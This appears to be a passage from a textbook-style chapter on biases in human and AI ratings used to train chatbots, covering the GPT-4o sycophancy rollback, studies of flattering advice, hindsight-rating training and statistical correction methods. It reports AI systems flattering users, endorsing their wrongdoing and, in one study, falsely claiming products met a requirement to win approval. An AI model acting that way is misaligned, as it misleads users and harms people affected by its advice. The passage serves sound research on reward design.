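So far we have assumed that people's answers express preferences. Survey researchers have doubted this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same problem affects the ratings used to train AI. They looked for it in PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which a person had scored exactly the same answer to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases into four categories:

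| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: put together on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or carelessness about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
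| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

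These examples don't show how common such ratings are. The 44 cases qualified only because their scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The 44 came from a set of 136 pairs of similar items with conflicting scores. In about half of those pairs, the chatbot's answers differed, which is a good reason to score them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues' estimates of how often similar items in PRISM get conflicting scores range from 20% in the main analysis to 55% in a robustness check, and neither estimate is limited to identical answers.

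Their categories also depend on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues classed the "Hello" scores as a non-attitude because they couldn't imagine a preference that would explain them. But MacGlashan and colleagues' participants gave the same step different feedback depending on the dog's earlier behaviour. People may likewise score a greeting by comparing it with the chatbot's other replies, in which case the scores would contain information about that comparison.

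The paper argues that these problems are especially common in judgements about values. The PRISM cases support only part of that argument. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, other routine exchanges or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, and Ghafouri and colleagues classed three of them as constructed preferences and one as genuine. People may therefore have unstable views about moral questions rather than no views at all.

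### How much this weakens the other surveys

Random answers can't explain the main results about self-driving cars. If a fifth of the respondents in the first survey answered by tossing a coin, the rest must have approved of the sacrifice 82.5% of the time, because coin tosses pull any majority towards 50%. Approval also rose with the number of lives saved, and the same people gave very different scores to the two kinds of car. Random answers would have weakened both patterns.

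Constructed preferences are a more serious problem. Presumably few respondents had ever considered whether to buy a car that might kill them, so many probably worked out an answer on the spot. A question about morality draws attention to the pedestrians, while one about buying draws attention to the family in the back seat. The gap between the answers is still evidence that people respond differently to the two questions, but the exact medians of 50 and 19 are less reliable because different wording might have changed them.

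Moral Machine's averages would be biased if its wording or pictures pushed everyone's answers in the same direction. PluriHarms offers a small test of this with three pairs of equivalent requests. In two pairs, the average scores were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3 in one, 6.2 and 6.2 in the other), so individual inconsistencies cancelled out, as Noothigattu and colleagues would expect. The third pair, the reactor requests, averaged 79.6 and 64.7. If those requests really are equivalent, the wording created a shared bias of about 15 points.

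Groups' ratings may also differ because people understand a word differently. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal this, since each person may apply their own meaning consistently. When Black participants rated answers as more emotionally aware, they may have valued the answers differently or understood "emotionally aware" differently. Ali and colleagues gave everyone a definition, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

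Developers might discard inconsistent raters, but this could change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency. Another explanation is that careless raters drift towards the middle of the scale. If careful raters average 70 on a set of mostly harmful requests, someone who clicks at random will average about 50 and look lenient, but the same person would look strict on mostly harmless requests. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the majority's verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

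The available evidence doesn't show that people with a stake give more reliable ratings than bystanders, as they might if they held firmer preferences. Among 97 PluriHarms raters, those with more experience of toxicity were not noticeably more consistent than the rest. But the requests ranged from reactors to school records, so that experience was irrelevant to most of them. A fairer test would show threatening messages twice, some weeks apart, to people who have and haven't received such messages, and compare how much each group's ratings change.

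## Evidence from AI products trained on users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval a new role in training GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days. Users seem well placed to rate a chatbot's answers, because they have a stake in them and know their own circumstances better than a contractor or survey respondent could. If observers went wrong only because the outcome affects somebody else, training on users' own approval would have solved the problem.

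### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained what happened in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, and the software developer Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and is much more detailed. *Sycophancy* here means excessive flattery or agreement. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

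OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The signals' relative weights shape what the model learns. The April update included several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. As an invented example, suppose the candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.82. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.80, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

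OpenAI suspects that something like this happened, but its account doesn't prove it:

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs data | As fact |
| The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic | As fact |
| Each change had looked beneficial on its own | As fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
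| Users' feedback amplified the shift | As likely |
| ChatGPT's memory of users makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI's first post was more confident, stating that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this caused the sycophancy. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training, whereas the second post described a signal that was new in this update. Both could be true if the company had previously used the data in another way.

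Before the launch, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. The only warning came from the company's expert testers, some of whom thought the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users liked it.

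The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward agreement, a model trained to win their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. The expert testers may have noticed more because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles, not deciding whether they liked it agreeing with them.

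Chatbots may also pick up flattery from the text they learn from. Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist interviewed in Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír?* (2026), attributes it to this text because people like to please one another and their writing reflects this. That could explain why chatbots in general flatter people. It explains less well why one update made GPT-4o more flattering, because the previous version had presumably learned from mostly the same text. But the update did include fresher data, so the text can't be ruled out as a cause.

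### Flattering advice and the person who never rates

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that users reward flattery. They first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

| What the models responded to | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
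|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | not reported | 47% |

The paper's headline figure, that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, appears to be the average of three percentage-point gaps (48, 51 and 47). The second row contains a 0% because the researchers selected posts on which the community had ruled against the author.

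A language model classified the answers, and the percentages cover only those that clearly took a side. For the harmful acts, typically 1,432 of the 6,560 answers did. If none of the other answers endorsed the act, the models endorsed it in roughly a tenth of all cases rather than nearly half.

In one case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered "No", praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

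Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such answers. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches.

Participants who received endorsement rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale for real conflicts and by 1.53 and 2.04 for imagined ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points for real conflicts and by 1.03 and 1.45 for imagined ones. Half of them apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with 75% of those who received criticism. Yet participants who received endorsement rated the answers 9% to 15% higher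 in quality and were more inclined to use the same source again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but had no significant effect on how far it swayed them.

This supports OpenAI's suspicion that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also shows a problem that more accurate self-reports wouldn't solve, which is that the other person in the conflict is affected by the advice but never rates it. Suppose a user values a flattering answer 1 point more than a candid one, but the flattering answer leads the user not to apologise to a friend, which leaves the friend 3 points worse off. The candid answer is better by 2 points overall, but the user's rating reflects only the 1 point in favour of flattery. The user may not think of the friend's loss, because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's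 perspective.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took "neutral" answers as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference in willingness to apologise comes from endorsement reducing it and how much from criticism increasing it. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may not have owed an apology. The researchers also didn't contact the other people involved, so harm to them is a reasonable inference but wasn't measured.

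### Rating after the consequences are known

Ratings might improve if users gave them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating depends on how the user *expects* things to turn out, and that the chatbot can influence this expectation. (Lang and colleagues' observers were similarly misled by what a log left out.) Let $U(s)$ be the value to the user of outcome $s$, $b(s)$ the probability the user gives it after the conversation, and $P(s)$ the probability given by a simulation that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. In simplified form,

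$$\text{immediate value} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight value} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, so a suitable one is worth 1 and an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the chatbot's description makes the shopper 90% sure that a television is suitable, the television's immediate value is 0.8. If the real chance is 10%, its hindsight value is −0.8. The chatbot can exaggerate to raise the immediate value, but this won't raise the hindsight value. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors give the chatbot no incentive to mislead anyone.

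The training procedure has four steps:

1. A user asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see their features, but the user can't.
2. The user buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates the consequences, such as discovering that the television isn't 8K.
4. An evaluator who knows the consequences compares two such episodes, and the developers train the chatbot on these choices.

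The training used a larger language model instead of people. This model simulated the user, the evaluator and the world, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice).

Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit to a shopper as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $625 when $500 would have been enough scores 0.8. When they trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. The version trained with hindsight correctly answered that none did.

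They then tested two trained shopping chatbots on 200 real people, half with each chatbot. Each participant received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
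|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most important for product testing. A developer who compared the two chatbots by immediate ratings would see almost no difference, and might choose the one that left its users worse off. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the real benefit. This result is also the best evidence in this area that people can misjudge an outcome that affects only themselves, at least until they learn how it turned out.

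Shopping suits the method unusually well because the researchers assigned each person's requirement and could check whether a television met it. For advice about a quarrel with a friend, the simulation would have to predict how the friend would react, and the evaluator would have to count the friend's feelings. Otherwise, the user could be satisfied in hindsight with never having apologised.

In its first post, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in its feedback. This should help in cases like the television, where users eventually discover the problem. But long-term user satisfaction is close to the "long-term life satisfaction" that Hibbard's design rewarded, and he conceded that a machine could increase that by making people easier to satisfy.

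### Emotional support and online votes

Users who seek emotional support from an AI may never discover that its answer was mistaken. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no special role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models scored the answers on *soothing* (comforting the person), *reframing* (offering another way to see the situation) and *endorsing* (agreeing with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame).

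The friend and therapist roles both made the answers more soothing. The friend role also increased endorsement by 0.21 standard deviations and slightly reduced reframing, while the therapist role reduced endorsement by 0.10 and increased reframing by 0.22.

To find out whether ordinary readers notice such differences, the researchers showed 94 US adults answers to 30 of the posts. Two clinically trained raters had both found endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the ordinary readers detected it in only 18 of them. The readers rated the friend's and the therapist's answers about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4).

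Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred to be endorsed, while these readers were roughly indifferent. Neither group's ratings would discourage a chatbot from endorsing too much. But these readers were observers judging answers to strangers. A user in distress, who knows what really happened, might notice more, or might be too upset to notice anything. The 60% is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%.

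Endorsement isn't always a mistake, because some people who complain of unfair treatment are right. Even the two trained raters agreed only moderately on endorsement (0.40 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement). Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards, so they can't show that the endorsing answers did harm.

Liang and colleagues used a language model in place of human raters, which is cheaper but assumes that its ratings match theirs. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption on 1.17 million answers to questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They divided the answers to each question into four levels by votes, then asked language models to write answers suited to each level. Another model scored all the answers on logic, emotion and expression.

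When aiming for more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. The answers that got more votes tended to be more emotional and more memorably written. A statistical rule learned from the models' answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.947. Its correlation on people's answers was −0.073, no better than guessing. Four language models that ranked people's answers directly also did badly, with correlations between −0.127 and 0.182.

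A developer therefore can't assume that simulated users will reward what real users reward. But matching the votes more closely wouldn't necessarily benefit anyone, because votes usually come from passers-by rather than the person who asked, and an emotional answer can be popular even when it is bad advice. Zhang and colleagues treat votes only as a signal of engagement. They found that people who compared AI-written answers with matched human ones preferred the AI-written ones 60% of the time, so two measures of approval can favour different answers.

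### From users' approval to experts' tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. By October 2026 it had retired GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-5 is less than a third as sycophantic as the model it replaced, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. More than 80 licensed experts have also advised the company on a new test of how its models respond to people in distress, whether from a crisis or from everyday problems with relationships and stress.

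These are mostly the company's own figures, although the article also cites independent studies that found improvements in later models. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes Reddit users who find ChatGPT as flattering as ever and others who find it much less so. In one of its reporter's five informal tests, ChatGPT agreed only in part that social media has made people happier, but answered "Broadly, yes" to the claim that it has made them lonelier. These answers may show slight flattery, or ChatGPT may have rated the second claim as more plausible.

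None of these statements explains how OpenAI now uses thumbs data in training, but they describe a greater role for experts. Experts are also observers judging what is good for someone else. They may recognise when agreement that users enjoy is harmful, but they don't know the user's life, and their standards can be biased too.

### Who presses the button

Rating a chatbot's answers is optional, and as Metz and colleagues cautioned, the users who do it tend to feel strongly. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people like a flattering answer and 400 are uneasy about it. If 5% of the first group give it a thumbs up and 2% of the second give it a thumbs down, the developer gets 30 thumbs up and 8 thumbs down, or 79% approval instead of 60%. People who find a chatbot's flattery unbearable may also stop using it, and then the developer no longer gets their ratings.

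OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave the thumbs signal, how many people supplied it, or the detailed results of its A/B test, so outsiders can't check whether the signal was strong enough to have the effect the company suspects.

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the extra sycophancy, but it reversed every change at once. To isolate the role of users' approval, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without the thumbs signal and compare the two models, but neither of its accounts reports such a comparison. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, not whether its advice left them or anyone else better off.

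## Statistical methods for correcting observers' bias

Developers who suspect that their ratings are biased can try to correct them statistically. How well this works depends mainly on whether the observers share the bias. Developers can detect that one nurse marks more harshly than her colleagues by comparing their ratings, but they need information from another source to correct a bias that all the nurses share.

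### Estimating each observer's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from a problem with patient records. Several people record the same fact about a patient, they disagree, and nobody knows the right answer. Their method estimates each observer's error rates anyway:

1. Guess the true answers, for instance by majority vote.
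2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each observer was wrong.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer in each case, giving more weight to the more accurate observers.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

The full method gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer because, for example, a nurse may often miss distress but rarely report it when it is absent. A simpler version gives each observer a single accuracy rate. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each judge whether 100 care-home residents are content, and we know that about half of the residents are.

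| Who disagrees with the other two | Residents |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47 |
| Ann | 11 |
| Ben | 21 |
| Cara | 21 |

The majority vote provides the first guess. Ann agrees with it for 89 residents, and Ben and Cara for 79 each, so their estimated accuracies are 89%, 79% and 79%. Now take the 11 residents on whom Ann stands alone. By Bayes' rule, the odds that she is right and the other two are wrong are

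$$\frac{0.89}{0.11} \times \frac{0.21}{0.79} \times \frac{0.21}{0.79} \approx 0.57$$

This makes the probability that Ann is right about 36%, whereas the majority vote treated her as wrong. In the second round, those 11 cases count only partly in favour of Ben and Cara, whose estimated accuracy falls to about 75%. The probability that Ann is right just passes 50% by the third round and settles at 78%. The final accuracies are 95% for Ann and 70% for each of the others. Observers with exactly these accuracies would, on average, produce the counts in the table, so the method has recovered the accuracies without an answer key. The final labels are right for about 95% of the residents, compared with about 89% for the majority vote.

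Two observers are not enough to estimate each one's accuracy, because a disagreement between them doesn't reveal who made the mistake. With three, each pair has its own rate of agreement (68%, 68% and 58% in this example), and those three rates determine the three accuracies. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that three observers are also enough for the full method, under mild conditions, if they label enough of the same cases.

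The table is still ambiguous, because observers who are right only 5%, 30% and 30% of the time would produce the same one if every correct answer were reversed. This is a small instance of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for values in general, and it means the method has to assume that observers are mostly right. The repeated steps can also settle on a solution that isn't the best one, depending on the starting guess.

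The gains on real data vary. Ibrahim and colleagues report that replacing the majority vote with the Dawid–Skene method reduced the share of wrong labels in three sets from paid online workers, for which researchers knew the correct answers. The share fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, from 21.3% to 12.0% and from 10.3% to 7.3%.

### How a shared bias passes for the truth

The method also assumes that, given the true answer for a resident, observers make mistakes independently of one another, which is false when they share a bias.

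Suppose 30 of the 100 residents are quiet but content. Ann recognises this, but Ben and Cara mistake their quietness for unhappiness. All three are right about the other 70. Because Ben and Cara form the majority in all 30 disputed cases, the first round estimates their accuracy at 100% and Ann's at 70%. In fact, Ann's accuracy is 100% and theirs is 70%, and further rounds don't correct the estimates. If Ann had made the same mistake, there would be no disagreements, and the method would estimate all three to be 100% accurate.

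AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters, have this problem to an unusual degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

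independent judges. In the main test the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, and the best single model scored 71.8%.

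Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy. Across four datasets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. However, those answers were the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a bias those people shared would have counted as correct.

A likely cause, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), is that language models share training data, model families and later training. Some newer methods therefore try to model the dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one that groups similar observers and estimates each group's collective errors, which improved accuracy in a simulation. *CARE* (2026) separates an answer's quality from hidden factors that sway all the judges, such as length or formality. *JABER* (2026) assigns probabilities to two explanations of agreement, that the label is correct and that the judges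 share a bias, and updates them as new judgements arrive.

These methods are an improvement because they don't treat every agreement between observers as independent evidence. But they need some information that separates the observers' bias from the quality of what they are rating. If every nurse who visits a home mistakes quietness for unhappiness, a model of the nurses' ratings can't distinguish that mistake from real unhappiness among the quiet residents.

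### Pooling raters who want different things

The Dawid–Skene method suits questions with a right answer, but reward models usually pool comparisons from people who may disagree about what is good, without recording who made which comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, income, mood and biases. The paper proves that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other options.

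Suppose 100 raters compare three plans for a resident's afternoon. Fifty-five raters rank a quiet afternoon first, a short walk second and an outing last. The other 45 rank the walk first, the outing second and the quiet afternoon last.

| Option | Wins against quiet | Wins against walk | Wins against outing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet afternoon | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Short walk | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
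| Outing | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model scores the walk highest, though most raters rank it second. A majority prefers the quiet afternoon to either alternative. Without the outing, the quiet afternoon would have won 55 to 45, so including an option that no rater ranks first changes the result.

The walk may still be a good compromise, depending on how strongly people feel:

| | Quiet afternoon | Short walk | Outing |
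|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** value to the 55 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| value to the 45 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| average | 5.5 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| **Case 2:** value to the 55 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| value to the 45 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| average | 1.65 | 5.6 | 0.45 |

On average, the quiet afternoon is much better in case 1 and the walk is much better in case 2, yet both cases produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context. Methods can recover it in favourable conditions, such as when hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every option.

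Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

### Learning a range of values

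Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a reward model that outputs a distribution of values for each option instead of one number. In one version, option $a$ gets an average $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, and the chance that a rater prefers it to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters agree about an option, its spread should be small. If some love it and others hate it, the spread should be large, and more data won't make it shrink.

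They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard applied. Differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in value for a model trained only on the helpfulness half, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness half, and 53% for one trained on both. The drop correctly indicates that the combined data lacked relevant information.

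The spread can also make a system more cautious. The researchers collected *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. Another version of the new method, when it scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

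A wide spread in the ratings is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which raters are right. Relatives may disagree about a sedative because some of them know the patient better. And when all observers make the same mistake about an option, the spread is small and the cautious score is no safer than the ordinary one.

### Modelling individual raters

A developer who records who made each comparison can model the raters separately. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume that everyone cares about the same set of features but weights them differently. If $\phi(x)$ lists the features of outcome $x$ and $w_h$ lists the weights of person $h$, the person's reward is

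$$r_h(x) = \phi(x) \cdot w_h$$

Suppose a quiet day scores 3 for safety and 1 for company, while an outing scores 1 and 3. A daughter who gives safety a weight of 1 and company a weight of 0.5 values the quiet day at 3.5 and the outing at 2.5. Her brother, whose weights are 0.5 and 1, values the quiet day at 2.5 and the outing at 3.5. In practice, a neural network learns the features from many raters' comparisons, without anyone naming them. The network then stays fixed while the software fits a new person's weights.

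Only the weights must be learned for a new user, so a few answers are enough. Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 500 synthetic users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After 10 comparisons from a user, the model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which saw the same 10 comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. Few real people choose answers by their number of adverbs, so this result is weak evidence of how well such models would predict ordinary preferences. In a more realistic test, existing reward models simulated the users. The method matched or beat a single pooled model in most cases, but by a smaller margin than in the first test.

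Their theory also implies that some error remains if the number of raters stays fixed, however many comparisons each one makes. With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to recruit more raters and ask each for fewer comparisons.

Individual models are an obvious improvement for chatbot users, who rate answers to their own questions. They help less when a patient's children supply the ratings, because the software can learn precisely what his daughter and son would each choose, but not whose choices are closer to his own. If he can still make 30 comparisons himself, the software could learn his weights and use them when he no longer can. This would require his values to stay the same as his illness progresses.

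In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) model how evaluators combine several criteria into one overall score. They assume only that a higher mark on a criterion never lowers the overall score. Researchers more often assume a weighted sum, but Kitch and Shah prove that fitting a weighted sum can be about as bad as guessing for some patterns of preference. On Tripadvisor hotel reviews, their method cut the avoidable part of the error by up to 69% compared with a weighted sum, although much of the remaining variation was noise.

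One study applied a bias-correction method to reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference. If a reviewer's overall score was higher than the reviewing community would normally give for the same marks on soundness, presentation and contribution, the study treated the difference as that reviewer's bias. Under a simplified model of the conference's decision process, removing these differences would change nearly 16% of decisions. The correction makes the process more consistent, but if the whole community undervalues careful, unexciting work, it pulls dissenting reviewers' scores towards that mistake.

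### Choosing whom to ask

Developers could also choose the best observer for each question. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give each teacher a rationality $\beta$, so that the chance of choosing the better of two options is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\text{difference in value})}}$$

For each pair of options, their algorithm calculates how much an answer from each teacher can be expected to reduce the error in its estimates. It asks the teacher with the largest expected reduction, updates its estimates and moves on to another pair.

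A less rational teacher is often better than the most rational one. Suppose A is better than B by either 0.5 or 2. A teacher with rationality $\beta = 10$ chooses A at least 99% of the time in both cases, so the answers hardly reveal the size of the gap. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ chooses A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2, so repeated answers reveal the size of the gap, which matters for decisions that involve risk.

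The result applies to *noisy* teachers, who make more mistakes when options are close. But a biased teacher, such as a visitor who always underrates quiet days, would give consistent answers and look highly rational. Barnett and colleagues also assume that the algorithm is given each teacher's $\beta$ in advance, and their proof that it eventually learns the true values requires every $\beta$ to be positive.

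### Measuring a shared bias with self-reports

Comparing observers' ratings with a few self-reports can expose a bias that all the observers share. Suppose a developer has observers' ratings of 10,000 patients, with an average of 5.2, and self-reports from a random 200 of those patients. In those 200 pairs, the self-report is 0.9 higher on average. Adding the average difference to the average rating gives a corrected mean of

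$$5.2 + 0.9 = 6.1$$

Survey statisticians have long used sums like this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the idea for data in which a machine-learning model supplies the cheap numbers, in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. If both the ratings and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{2^2}{200}} \approx 0.143$$

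and the 95% interval is 6.1 plus or minus 0.28, or about 5.8 to 6.4. The method needs no theory of why observers are wrong, and it doesn't matter whether they all make the same mistake.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs. A million ratings would leave the interval practically unchanged, while 800 pairs would halve it. The ratings may not be worth having, because if self-reports also have a standard deviation of 2, the 200 self-reports alone would give an equally narrow interval. In this simple version, ratings help only when their correlation with self-reports is above 0.5. Later refinements give weakly related ratings less weight so that they do no harm, but at a correlation of 0.3 the interval would still be less than 5% narrower than with self-reports alone. Caregivers and patients agreed so weakly in Malmö that ratings could realistically add this little.

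A correction to the overall average also doesn't fix a reward model, which has to rank options. If quiet days are truly 2 points better than organised activities, but relatives underrate quiet days by 3 and judge organised activities correctly, the ratings put quiet days 1 point behind. Adding the same number to both doesn't change the order, so the developer has to estimate the bias separately for each kind of day. With 5,000 ratings and 100 pairs for each kind, the margin of error on the difference between the corrected averages would be about 0.56, which is small enough to detect the 2-point advantage. Four pairs for each of 50 kinds of day would be far too few.

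### When the people who can answer are different

The calculation assumes that the 200 patients are a random sample of the 10,000. In practice, they are the patients who *can* answer. Suppose that 60% of the 10,000 can, and that observers underrate them by 0.9. The true average then depends on the bias for the other 40%:

| Observers underrate those who can't answer by | True average | Corrected average |
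|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.74 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2.5 | 6.74 | 6.1 |

In the top and bottom rows, the true value lies outside the interval of 5.8 to 6.4. Collecting more pairs would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

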